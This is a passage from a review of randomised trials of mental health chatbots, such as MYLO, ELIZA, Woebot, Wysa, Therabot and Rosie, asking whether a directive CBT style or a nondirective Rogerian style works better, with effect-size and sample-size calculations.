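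ELIZA imitates only the surface of Rogers's method, because it rearranges the user's words and cannot guess the feeling behind them. But developers kept using the technique for decades. According to *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling*, Bonobot, a motivational interviewing chatbot for stress, is built on ELIZA and fills in templates when it detects keywords. The 30 graduate students who tried it liked its questions but not its prewritten reflections.

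The psychologist Warren Mansell developed MYLO (Manage Your Life Online) at the University of Manchester. It imitates a therapist who uses the method of levels. Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Artificial Therapist (Manage Your Life Online) to Support the Mental Health* that this therapy is based on perceptual control theory. According to this theory, people have a hierarchy of goals and become distressed when two of them conflict, because they then lose control over both. An inbuilt learning process called reorganisation can resolve the conflict, but only if the person keeps their attention on the higher goal that drives the conflict. The therapist therefore also asks about any background thoughts that surface as the client talks.

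MYLO looks for key terms in what the user types and picks a question to match. Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, write that the choice also depends on people's past ratings of each pairing of question and term. In one conversation, a user writes that their mother is ill and that they feel sad. MYLO asks how the sadness is right now. The user then mentions feeling helpless, and MYLO asks why this is important. The user's reply describes the kind of conflict the theory predicts, between feeling that they should always help their family and knowing that they cannot help with this illness.

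MYLO directs the process by drawing the user's attention to a feeling and why it matters, but leaves the content to the user. It does not point out the conflict, say what to do about it or set homework. Its questions are not perfectly neutral about content, because asking why helplessness matters implies that there is a goal behind the feeling. Neither MYLO nor ELIZA delivers CBT, so a trial between them can't show whether a chatbot should teach people to test their thoughts. It can only compare guiding the user's attention with following the user's lead, and only to the extent that ELIZA really follows it.

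### Three trials of MYLO against ELIZA

In *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)*, Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 48 students to discuss a current problem with either MYLO or a comparison program. Distress fell in both groups. The difference in how much it fell was small (effect size 0.31), and the trial was too small to distinguish it from zero. Students found MYLO more helpful and reported that it had done more to resolve their problem.

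Bird and colleagues repeated the comparison online with students and staff from two English universities. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* (Bennion, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reports a later trial with adults aged 51 to 90, in which the researchers redesigned ELIZA's screen to look like MYLO's. In both trials, people had one conversation about a problem and rated their distress about it from 0 to 10 beforehand, straight afterwards and two weeks later.

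| | Bird and colleagues | Bennion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 213 enrolled, 171 randomised | 112 randomised |
| MYLO: distress before, after and at two weeks | 6.42, 5.12, 4.29 | 6.17, 3.68, 3.21 |
| ELIZA: distress before, after and at two weeks | 6.34, 5.47, 4.78 | 6.02, 4.45, 4.23 |
| Problem resolution at two weeks | No clear difference | 3.77 with MYLO, 3.04 with ELIZA (not significant) |
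| Helpfulness after the session | Higher with MYLO | 2.94 with MYLO, 1.43 with ELIZA, out of 10 |
| Average time spent | 13 minutes with MYLO, 5 with ELIZA | 24 minutes with MYLO, 15 with ELIZA |
| Scores available at two weeks | 32 of 85 with MYLO, 35 of 86 with ELIZA | 47 of 59 with MYLO, 47 of 53 with ELIZA |

Bird and colleagues found no significant difference in distress between MYLO's users and ELIZA's. MYLO's users reported more progress on their problem straight after the session, but ELIZA's users had largely caught up two weeks later. More than 60% of participants did not return for the two-week questionnaire, and the scores in the table were calculated as if their distress had not changed since the session. Among those who did return, average distress was 3.07 with MYLO and 3.82 with ELIZA, a difference (effect size 0.31) that could easily be due to chance.

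The strongest result for MYLO is the two-week difference among Bennion and colleagues' older adults. With 47 people in each group, the effect size works out as follows:

difference = 4.23 − 3.21 = 1.02

pooled standard deviation = √((2.23² + 2.67²) / 2) = 2.46

d = 1.02 / 2.46 = 0.41

standard error of d ≈ √(2/47 + 0.41²/(4 × 47)) = 0.21

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.01 to 0.82, or from practically no difference to a large one. Bennion and colleagues compared the groups at three time points and found a significant difference only at this one, with a p-value of about 0.05. The usual correction for three comparisons would require a value below 0.017. The analysis also left out 20% of the people assigned to MYLO and 11% of those assigned to ELIZA. If people who got no benefit from MYLO were the most likely to leave, excluding them would have made MYLO look more effective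 than it was.

None of the three trials had a group without a chatbot, so the falls in distress may be ordinary recovery. Bennion and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress over the past week, both before and after the conversation, and the results support this possibility. Total scores fell by about a quarter in both groups, from 27.06 to 20.00 with MYLO and from 28.51 to 20.64 with ELIZA. Participants had only 24 hours to start the conversation, so the two questionnaires covered nearly the same week, and people probably judged that week less harshly the second time.

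The trials suggest that MYLO has a small advantage in reducing distress. The average effect size across the three trials, with more weight on the larger ones, is about 0.3, though this is imprecise because the trials handled missing participants differently. General symptoms fell about equally with both programs in the two larger trials. Researcher allegiance does not obviously explain the advantage, since Mansell took part in the two Manchester trials but the largest difference came from Bennion's team in Sheffield.

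MYLO's advantage over ELIZA is clearer in the helpfulness ratings, but both programs were rated low. Older adults gave MYLO about 3 out of 10 and ELIZA less than 2, and both scored below the usual pass mark for usability.

### A structured chatbot against ordinary ChatGPT

A more recent trial used generative chatbots. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 60 people to ordinary ChatGPT, 43 to no treatment and 44 to ChatMind, a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, which spends little time on the causes of a problem. ChatMind first established the user's problem and what they hoped for, then guided them to a solution or a small step towards one. The ChatGPT group was told to talk about whatever was bothering them. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

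Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment (effect size 0.47), and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no treatment (0.44). The effect size for the difference between the two chatbots was 0.03 in ChatMind's favour, with a confidence interval from 0.46 in favour of ChatMind to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT. For anxiety, the difference was 0.11 in ChatMind's favour. Both differences were far from significant.

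This result makes it unlikely that a structured method is much better than an unstructured conversation with a capable model, at least for people who are not in psychiatric treatment. It doesn't establish that the two chatbots work equally well, because the interval includes differences larger than most of those between therapies for depression, and Kuta had planned the trial to detect a very large effect of 1.24.

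People seem to have found it harder to stick with the structured chatbot. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. But the researchers counted ChatMind sessions from app records and relied on weekly confirmations from ChatGPT users, who may have overstated how many they completed. ChatMind also required a promotional code. The paper's dropout figures conflict. A table lists dropout as 66% for ChatMind and 47% for ChatGPT, but according to the text, 64% of the ChatMind group and 60% of the ChatGPT group completed the final survey. Only the table's figures suggest that structure led people to drop out.

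The trial is also only a partial test of directiveness. Solution-focused therapy directs the process by repeatedly bringing the user back to goals and next steps. Nobody set ChatGPT's style in advance, and general-purpose models often give a lot of advice, so the ChatGPT group may have received more direction than the therapy chatbot group, even if it was less systematic.

### Smoking chatbots

Trials of chatbots for smokers have separated the parts of a chatbot's style more carefully, although they measure readiness to quit rather than distress. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* describes four versions of MIBot, a Canadian chatbot for smokers who are unsure about quitting. MIBot asks five open questions, beginning with what the person likes most and least about smoking. The simplest version responded to each answer with "Thank you". The other three responded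 with a reflection written by a language model, and the most advanced also asked follow-up questions.

The researchers tested the versions on 349 smokers. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence in being able to quit rose by 1.0 point within a week with the version that only asked questions, and by 1.2 or 1.3 points with the versions that reflected. A difference of 0.3 points is an effect size of about 0.14, far too small to detect with 52 people in the questions-only group. Only the most advanced version clearly raised both readiness to quit and the importance people attached to quitting, but its extra questions may explain this. Attempts to quit did not increase in any of the three groups with a count from before the conversation.

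The researchers recruited a new group of users for each version of MIBot between July and November 2022 rather than randomly assigning users to versions, so the groups may have differed from the start. The reflections, generated by an early language model called GPT-2 XL, were also poor by current standards. When raters applied strict criteria to the improved generator, they accepted only 55% of its reflections as consistent with motivational interviewing. A typical mistake was to tell someone who wanted to quit that they wanted to keep smoking. The team added a filter to remove bad reflections, but it was right only about 70% of the time.

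Most versions of MIBot followed a reflection by asking, "Did that make sense?" If the user said no, MIBot thanked them for helping it improve and carried on. A counsellor would have used the correction to try again. MIBot's results therefore show that an uncorrected reflection adds little to a good open question, but they don't show what a counsellor's reflections would add.

Two Dutch experiments used random assignment. In one of them, *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022), 153 smokers used a scripted chatbot that was either neutral or used motivational interviewing. Both versions covered the same topics in the same order. Where the motivational version offered a reflection, the neutral one repeated the user's words or said something like "Got it, let's move on". The motivational version also asked users for their own reasons to quit, while the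 neutral one listed common reasons. Engagement, working alliance and perceived empathy did not differ significantly between the groups, and motivation to quit rose in both.

*Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot that used motivational interviewing with a confrontational one. The confrontational chatbot gave unrequested facts about the risks of smoking, challenged users' excuses and told them how to quit. The 229 smokers in the analysis rated the motivational chatbot higher for empathy (3.59 against 2.94 out of 5), alliance and satisfaction. The groups barely differed in intention to quit (6.26 and 5.91 out of 10) or in confidence that they could refrain from smoking.

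An exploratory analysis was more favorable to motivational interviewing. Between the first and second sessions, intention to quit rose by 0.55 points with the motivational chatbot and 0.22 with the confrontational one. This small difference, measured over minutes, is weak evidence about quitting, especially since the participants were students with an average age of 21 who smoked about five cigarettes a day.

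Style affected the conversation more than the outcome, as in the 1993 trial by Miller and colleagues. The experiment also gives some support to the idea that people resist a program less than they resist a person. In interviews, only a few users of the confrontational chatbot said they felt coerced. One had expected to be told to quit and was surprised that "it wasn't like that". However, the confrontation was mild, since a clinical psychologist had reviewed the scripts.

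### Changing only the instructions

Language models allow a much cleaner comparison because researchers can keep the model and interface the same and change only the instructions. Terblanche and Brown (2026), in *Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots*, came close to this design with two coaching chatbots. Both took users through their goal, current situation, options and plan. The prompt told one chatbot to suggest, advise and recommend, and the other to ask open questions and let users find their own answers. The instructions that differed made up 8% of the prompt's words. Eight experienced coaches tried both chatbots and agreed that their styles clearly differed.

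The researchers then recruited British employees aged 25 to 45, and 79 people completed a session of 5 to 15 minutes with each chatbot. They rated the directive chatbot higher on two parts of the working alliance, agreement on goals (d = 0.59) and agreement on tasks (d = 0.31), but rated the bond about the same for both. They also expected the directive chatbot to be more useful (d = 0.38). Terblanche and Brown compared 12 such ratings, and only the difference on goals would remain statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons.

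People may therefore like advice from a chatbot, but this experiment cannot show whether the advice helps them. It did not measure symptoms, and participants gave their ratings right after a single conversation about work or personal goals. The prompts also restricted discussion of therapeutic issues. A chatbot that proposes a plan will naturally score well on a question about whether user and chatbot agree on one. Assignment was not random, because the directive group took part on one day and the nondirective group on the next. The coaches who tested the chatbots preferred the nondirective one, so professionals' preferences may be a poor guide to what users want.

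*PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared the system it is named after with a GPT model prompted to act like Rogers and with a human counsellor. The 27 Korean participants had sessions with all three in random order. PsyProbe keeps a running summary of the user's problem, its possible causes and its effects on daily life, then asks about whatever is missing. It doesn't ask about coping until the problem is clear, to avoid rushing towards solutions. Participants found it more natural than the Rogerian model and were more inclined to continue with it. A certified counsellor also judged that it understood the core problem better.

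PsyProbe steers the conversation by asking questions, which makes its approach closer to MYLO's than to CBT's. It also had a memory, a planner and a component that checked and revised its drafts, so users may have preferred it because it was better engineered, not because it was more directive. The study did not test whether users' symptoms improved.

Researchers can simulate participants instead of recruiting them. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) gave one model six different counselling prompts, from empathic to blaming, and had it advise simulated students. The paper describes the prompts as deliberate caricatures that differ in several ways at once. Such a simulation can suggest what to test, but it can't show whether a chatbot relieves symptoms, because simulated students have none.

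### Style, competence and technology

These trials are hard to interpret mainly because the chatbots differed in competence as well as style. ELIZA's method has changed little since 1966, while MYLO draws on a bank of questions written for particular problems and chosen partly by users' ratings. If a modern language model replaced ELIZA as the Rogerian chatbot, MYLO's small advantage might disappear or reverse. The trials support the claim that relevant questions work better than irrelevant ones more strongly than the claim that a directive style works better than a nondirective one.

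Poor technology probably also harms a nondirective chatbot more than a directive one. A CBT program can explain automatic thoughts and set out a thought record without understanding much of what the user types, because the exercise itself provides part of the help. A chatbot that only reflects and asks questions has no such exercise to offer, and users can see each misunderstanding. Older trials may therefore underestimate how well the nondirective style can work in a capable system. Kuta's trial did not use an obsolete chatbot as the comparison, but its chatbots still differed in software, access and structure.

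Users' expectations also matter. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues gave an updated MYLO to 24 young people in Western Australia in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The 13 who stayed all four weeks reported much less distress about their problems than at the start (d = 1.07), though there was no comparison group. In interviews, they said they had expected something like ChatGPT. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues argue that MYLO protects users from misinformation, and from having their existing beliefs confirmed, by not giving advice. But users who find the program old-fashioned may leave before they benefit from that protection.

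Users spent longer with MYLO than with ELIZA in both of the larger trials, so they may have benefited from more time thinking about their problem. Researchers could control for this by fixing the length of every conversation, but if good questions keep people talking, that would remove part of the effect they want to measure. It would be better to let the length vary and report it alongside the outcomes.

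The cleanest design would randomly assign users to one of two versions of the same model, with different instructions but the same memory, interface and safety messages. Baldo and colleagues found that models follow style instructions only loosely, so raters should read the conversations to check that the two versions differ in directiveness in practice. Other raters, unaware of the trial's purpose, could check that both versions understand users equally well.

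### How many people a decisive trial would need

The number depends mostly on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + z)² / d²

Here z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d, and 1.28 for a 90% chance.

| True difference between styles | People per group, 80% chance | People per group, 90% chance |
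|---|---|---|
| 0.41, as in the trial with older adults | 94 | 126 |
| 0.33, or two PHQ-9 points if the standard deviation is 6 | 142 | 190 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 526 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,102 |

The existing trials had far fewer participants than most of these numbers. Bird and colleagues and Bennion and colleagues both calculated that 104 people in total could detect a difference of 0.31, but the formula above gives about 330. Adjusting for each person's starting score reduces this number by only about a quarter if starting and final scores correlate at 0.5.

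A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is a sensible target for depression, since it is about the most that the trials with human therapists suggest, and there is no strong reason to expect a larger gap between two competent chatbots. With 526 people per group, a trial would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the styles were equally effective, it would also have about an 80% chance of showing that any difference was smaller than 0.2, so a negative result would be informative, unlike Kuta's.

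These figures count only people who complete the final questionnaire. If a third drop out, the trial has to start with nearly 1,600 people, or about 1,200 with the adjustment for starting scores. That is large for a psychotherapy trial, but recruitment is easier when no therapist has to see anyone. The trial should also last much longer than two or three weeks, because the difference between person-centred therapy and CBT in the Sheffield trial appeared only at 12 months. A chatbot trial of that length would probably lose more than a third of its participants.

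Even a trial of this size would show only whether average symptoms differ between the two styles. Testing whether people high in reactance do better with a nondirective chatbot would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size, because researchers would have to compare the effect of style between two halves of the sample. Detecting uncommon harms also takes a large sample. If 2% of users got worse with one style and 4% with the other, a trial would need about 1,140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

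## Trials of Woebot, Wysa and later CBT chatbots

Nobody has run a trial of that size comparing two chatbot styles. Most studies of mental health chatbots instead test whether people who use a particular app improve more than people who do not. Most of these apps use CBT, a directive approach, but they also ask people how they feel, reply sympathetically and send them a message the next day. Any of these features might help, so the apps' success may not be due to the directive style.

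### How Woebot and Wysa work

The psychologist Alison Darcy founded the company behind Woebot, which became the best-known CBT chatbot. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes its first version. The program began each conversation by asking users what was happening in their lives and how they felt. It then taught an idea from CBT with a short video or a word game about cognitive distortions, which are habitual errors of thinking such as expecting the worst. It also asked users to set a goal for the two-week trial and later asked about their progress. Conversations lasted between 90 seconds and 10 minutes, and the program sent a message every day or two to start another.

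Woebot's decision tree was the same for everyone and did not change with use. Users could tap a suggested answer or type their own, and a classifier interpreted typed answers at certain points in the conversation. On the first day, Woebot told users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person and might not understand what they needed.

Woebot used the answers to its opening questions mainly to choose the next lesson, although the questions sound like a nondirective counsellor's. Its sympathetic replies were also scripted. A user who reported loneliness read "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes", which is the sort of reassurance that Rogers ruled out. Fitzpatrick and colleagues list "reflection" among Woebot's features, by which they mean a weekly mood chart with a comment, for example that the user tends to become tired after periods of anxiety.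 Such a comment interprets the user's week, so it is not reflection in Rogers's sense.

Wysa, available since 2017, gives users more room to talk. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* describes user-led conversations with "AI-guided listening and support", self-help tools and the option of a human helper. The tools include reframing a thought, scheduling enjoyable activities and gratitude exercises. One person could use Wysa mostly as a listener and another mostly for the exercises. An average result for all Wysa users combines these two experiences. To separate them, researchers would need to know which parts of the app each person used.

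### What a difference from each comparison group can show

An app's measured effect in a trial is the effect of whatever its users received and the comparison group did not. For a CBT chatbot, that difference depends heavily on what the comparison group received.

| Comparison group | What only the chatbot group receives |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | CBT lessons, conversation, sympathy, mood tracking, reminders and the expectation of help |
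| General information to read | Nearly all of the above, though both groups learn some facts and may expect some help |
| CBT workbook | Conversation, sympathy and reminders, since both groups receive CBT lessons |
| A person delivering the same therapy | A program in place of a human helper |
| A chatbot with another style | The style, if the chatbots are otherwise alike |

A gain over a waiting list does not show that the directive part of the app caused the improvement. In trials with human therapists, nondirective supportive therapy beat control conditions by about 0.53 standard deviations. A chatbot that gave no lessons could plausibly beat a waiting list too, even if its effect were only half as large. Comparisons with waiting lists may also overstate a treatment's benefit, because people who expect treatment in a few weeks have a reason to put off looking for other help.

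Comparing a chatbot with a CBT workbook is a more demanding test, but it measures the effect of the conversation rather than the CBT, since both groups get the lessons. If the chatbot group improves more, the lessons can't explain the difference. If both groups improve equally, the lessons may have helped both, or both may have recovered as they would have without treatment. Only a third, untreated group could separate these explanations.

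### Woebot's trials

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 students who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. They randomly assigned 34 to Woebot for two weeks and sent the other 36 a link to an e-book about depression in college students. At the end, the average PHQ-9 score was 11.1 with Woebot and 13.7 with the e-book, an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

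The e-book was probably not a much stronger control than a waiting list. It contained no CBT exercises, and only 13 people left comments detailed enough to suggest that they had read it. Woebot's users checked in 12 times on average. In the e-book group, 31% gave no final scores, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically, and those estimates are reliable only if the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed.

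The Woebot group's answers to individual PHQ-9 questions weaken the case that the lessons caused its improvement. The largest change was on the question about moving slowly or being restless (d = 2.09), while the change in feeling down was only 0.14. Lessons on questioning gloomy thoughts should affect feeling down at least as much as restlessness. The group was small, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the lessons worked as intended.

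When Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked users what was best about Woebot, nine named the accountability of daily check-ins and seven its empathy or personality. Twelve mentioned learning something, but only two of them meant an insight into their thoughts. What people enjoy may not be what relieves their depression, but these answers fit the possibility that the daily check-ins mattered as much as the teaching. Fitzpatrick and colleagues recognised the problem and recommended an interactive CBT programme as the comparison in future trials.

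Later Woebot trials mostly used other comparisons. In *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, researchers randomly assigned teenagers to Woebot or a 12-week waiting list, and both groups continued their usual care with a primary care doctor. Woebot's lessons for teenagers also drew on interpersonal therapy and dialectical behaviour therapy, so this trial could not have isolated the effect of CBT even with a better comparison.

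*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes a more ambitious trial, which reportedly found four weeks of Woebot noninferior to a clinician-led CBT group. But according to the review, the trial reported no significance test or effect size. Similar averages do not establish noninferiority without a test like the one Barkham and colleagues used in Sheffield. And because both groups received CBT, even a convincing result would have shown whether Woebot could replace clinicians, not how well CBT works.

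New mothers also improved more with Woebot than on a waiting list. Shroff (2025), in *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety*, reports this difference at two and six weeks. Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026), in *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, tested a version written for new mothers. They describe the wider benefits for stress and mood as exploratory. Their team included a member of Woebot Health, the company behind the chatbot.

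Woebot Health closed its app, the most studied scripted CBT chatbot, on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The company had already begun to test generative AI. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports an exploratory randomised trial by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, all of whom worked at the company.

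### Wysa's users and Wysa's trial

Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian (2018) compared heavier and lighter users of the Wysa app in *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being*. PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 5.8 points among 108 heavier users and 3.5 points among 21 lighter users. Some of the team worked for Wysa.

*Evaluating the Potential and Pitfalls of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* describes the difference between heavier and lighter users as a moderate effect of 0.63. This figure is probably the chance that a randomly chosen heavier user improved more than a randomly chosen lighter one, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It is not Cohen's d, which is only about 0.35 (a 2.3-point difference between the averages, divided by a standard deviation of about 6.6).

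These people chose how much to use Wysa. Someone who feels better after a few conversations has a reason to continue, and someone who feels no better has a reason to stop, so improvement may have increased use as well as resulting from it. People with the energy to open an app every day may also have been recovering already.

A randomised trial in London avoided this problem but had others. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* offered Wysa to patients waiting for psychological therapy in the public health service. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, invited 625 and randomised only 76, in a 2:1 ratio, to Wysa or a control group. Over 12 weeks, depression scores improved by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

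These figures are only weak evidence against a benefit, because 30 of the 76 patients did not complete the trial. If the other 46 kept the two-to-one split and individual changes had a standard deviation of about five points, the confidence interval would extend about three points in each direction, so the trial could have missed a benefit as large as Woebot's over the e-book. The trial is more useful as a check on Inkster and colleagues' figures. If patients improve by 2.6 points while they wait, much of the 3.5-point improvement among Wysa's lighter users could have happened without the app.

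### Users' bond with the apps

Rogers expected the relationship to produce most of the benefit of therapy, so measures of the working alliance might show whether an app's listening matters. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* reports on about 36,000 new Woebot users who completed a working alliance questionnaire within three to five days of registering, out of about 177,000 invited. Their average bond score was 3.8 out of 5, similar to scores from some studies of human therapy. Among about 1,200 Wysa users who answered in their first five days, the average score for the whole alliance was 3.6. It rose to about 3.75 among the 226 who answered again a few days later. Employees of each company helped conduct the study of its app.

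These scores almost certainly overstate the typical user's bond with the app. Four in five of the people who received Woebot's invitation did not answer, and those who disliked the app were probably the least likely to answer. People in human therapy also usually rate the alliance after several hours with a therapist, whereas a Woebot user might have spent half an hour with the app.

The high scores suggest that many people can feel a bond with a program that instructs them, even a scripted one. This counts against a simple argument for nondirective chatbots, that people can't form such a bond. But neither study compared a version that taught with a version that only listened, so we can't tell from the scores whether people bonded with Woebot because of its lessons or in spite of them. The scores also fit the coaching experiment by Terblanche and Brown, in which people rated their bond with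 the directive and nondirective chatbots about the same.

### Therabot against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a generative chatbot further trained on example therapy conversations. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published that trial in 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults through Meta advertisements. All had clinically significant depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

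For four weeks, the 106 people in the Therabot group received a daily prompt to use the chatbot. For the next four weeks, they received no prompts but could still use it, according to The Mental Elf's appraisal. The 104 people on the waiting list had no access during these eight weeks.

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
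| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

With a standard deviation of six points, a difference of 3.5 is an effect size of nearly 0.6. The paper's effect sizes for depression are larger, between 0.85 and 0.90, presumably because they come from a statistical model rather than the raw averages. Either way, the difference is considerable. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

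Through ordinary recovery and the other effects of taking part, people on the waiting list had also improved by eight weeks, more than half as much as the Therabot group. Between weeks four and eight the two groups improved almost equally, by 1.80 and 1.59 points, so nearly all of Therabot's advantage came in the first month, when participants received daily prompts. People may learn what the chatbot can teach within a month, or it may help mainly while something reminds them to use it.

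The Therabot trial gives little help in choosing between directive and nondirective styles. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues on the promise of chatbots that combine "evidence-based techniques" with "important nonspecific factors", such as warmth and attention. Because the comparison group got neither, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The participants' ratings don't show this either. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that people trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional, but the trial had no group that saw a professional.

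Staff also monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four of the 106 users. The trial tested Therabot with clinicians supervising it, so a company that released the same model without them would be offering a different treatment.

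### The same therapy delivered in different ways

*AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial close to the comparison that Fitzpatrick and colleagues had asked for. For six weeks, 540 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety were given either a generative app from Limbic, a British company, or PDF workbooks. The trial is one of the largest in this field. Limbic sponsored it and employed the researchers.

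The app combined directive and nondirective styles. According to the trial's registration on Biotech Hunter, *Delivery Format of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Materials on Engagement and Outcomes*, CBT exercises and explanations appeared in a to-do list on a fixed schedule. Users could also chat freely with the AI, which acted as a "non-interventional, empathetic listener". The workbooks covered sleep, worry and low mood with explanations and CBT worksheets, but did not provide anyone to talk to.

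People used the app 2.4 times as much as the workbooks and for 3.8 times as long, but symptoms improved about as much with either. Allegiance is an unlikely explanation for this result, since a company has no reason to want its product to do no better than a PDF workbook.

Adding a sympathetic listener to CBT therefore did little for symptoms within six weeks, even though people spent far more time with it. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that conversation is the active part of a CBT chatbot. The trial had no untreated group, so it doesn't show whether the CBT lessons worked. It also didn't test a listener alone, and reflections may help someone who has nothing else more than someone who already has a worksheet to complete.

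In another trial, reported in 2026, Huang, Wu, Yang and colleagues kept the therapy roughly constant and changed who delivered it. They assigned 90 young adults with anxiety to four weeks of online CBT from ChatGPT, four weeks from peer counsellors, or no treatment. Participants in both CBT groups believed they were talking to an AI, which matters because people may judge the same sentence differently when they think a person wrote it.

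Anxiety fell in the ChatGPT group, but not significantly more than in the untreated group, and the improvement seemed to level off. Participants also felt they had benefited less from ChatGPT than from the hidden counsellors, and criticised its limited empathy and formulaic replies. If ChatGPT and the counsellors gave equally directive therapy, something else must explain the difference, perhaps how well each responded to the particular person. That would support Elliott's point that the value of a reflection depends on how it fits the moment.

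The study is too weak to establish this. Each group had only 30 people, whom Huang and colleagues selected from a larger project using criteria they had not preregistered. They also used ChatGPT-3.5, an old model. The counsellors were not licensed therapists, and training them to sound like an AI may have made them less flexible than human helpers normally are. Some participants found even the human counsellors mechanical. Neither group followed a session-by-session manual, so the amount of direction may have differed more than the design suggests.

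In a third trial, described in Dolan (2026), *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, 336 students used Kai, a chatbot that mixes CBT with other methods. After 12 weeks their anxiety was lower than that of students in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The result is encouraging for chatbots as a way to deliver help, but the two formats differ in many ways. Kai's users could write whenever they liked and had the chatbot to themselves, while students in group therapy shared a therapist at a fixed hour. The trial therefore doesn't show whether Kai should have given more advice or less.

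### A chatbot that did not help new parents

The longest trial tested Rosie, a generative chatbot for pregnant people and new parents from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that researchers randomised 400 people to Rosie or a monthly children's book club and followed them for 12 months. At the end, PHQ-9 scores differed by 0.23 points in Rosie's favour, with a confidence interval from 1.05 in its favour to 0.59 against it. GAD-7 scores differed by 0.10 points in the book club's favour.

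Rosie answers questions about health, so it would be a mistake to count this as a failure of CBT. In Maryland Today's *$3.7M NIH Grant Supports Development of Chatbot to Help New Moms, Babies*, one of its developers explained that a mother who asks what a fever looks like in her baby gets only the answer to that question. The user chooses the topic, as in nondirective therapy, but Rosie gives information where Rogers would have reflected the worry behind the question. It is an ordinary reference service and doesn't represent either directive or nondirective therapy well.

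The participants also had little room to improve, since their median starting scores of 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7 were below the usual threshold for even mild symptoms. The comparison group may have benefited a little from its book club, which sent families books and offered contact with staff. The trial does show that a chatbot can be popular without reducing anxiety or depression. Nearly everyone with access to Rosie asked it something, although they earned 50 cents for each question.

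Heavier users of Rosie had GAD-7 anxiety scores 1.63 points higher than lighter users. Inkster and colleagues, however, had found that heavier users of Wysa improved more. Probably neither association shows the chatbot's effect, because worried parents have more questions to ask and people who find a self-help app useful keep using it.

### What the pooled trials show

The recent meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials of CBT chatbots with 1,301 participants and found an effect on depression of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). For anxiety, eight trials with 1,161 participants gave an effect of 0.03, with a confidence interval that excludes any benefit larger than 0.15.

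*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a November 2026 meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The effect on depression was 0.21, or a little over one point on the PHQ-9, but the confidence interval included zero when calculated by a stricter method. The effect on anxiety, 0.14, was not statistically significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias and two had a low risk. Generative chatbots seemed more empathic than rule-based ones but did not produce a stronger alliance than other conversational programs.

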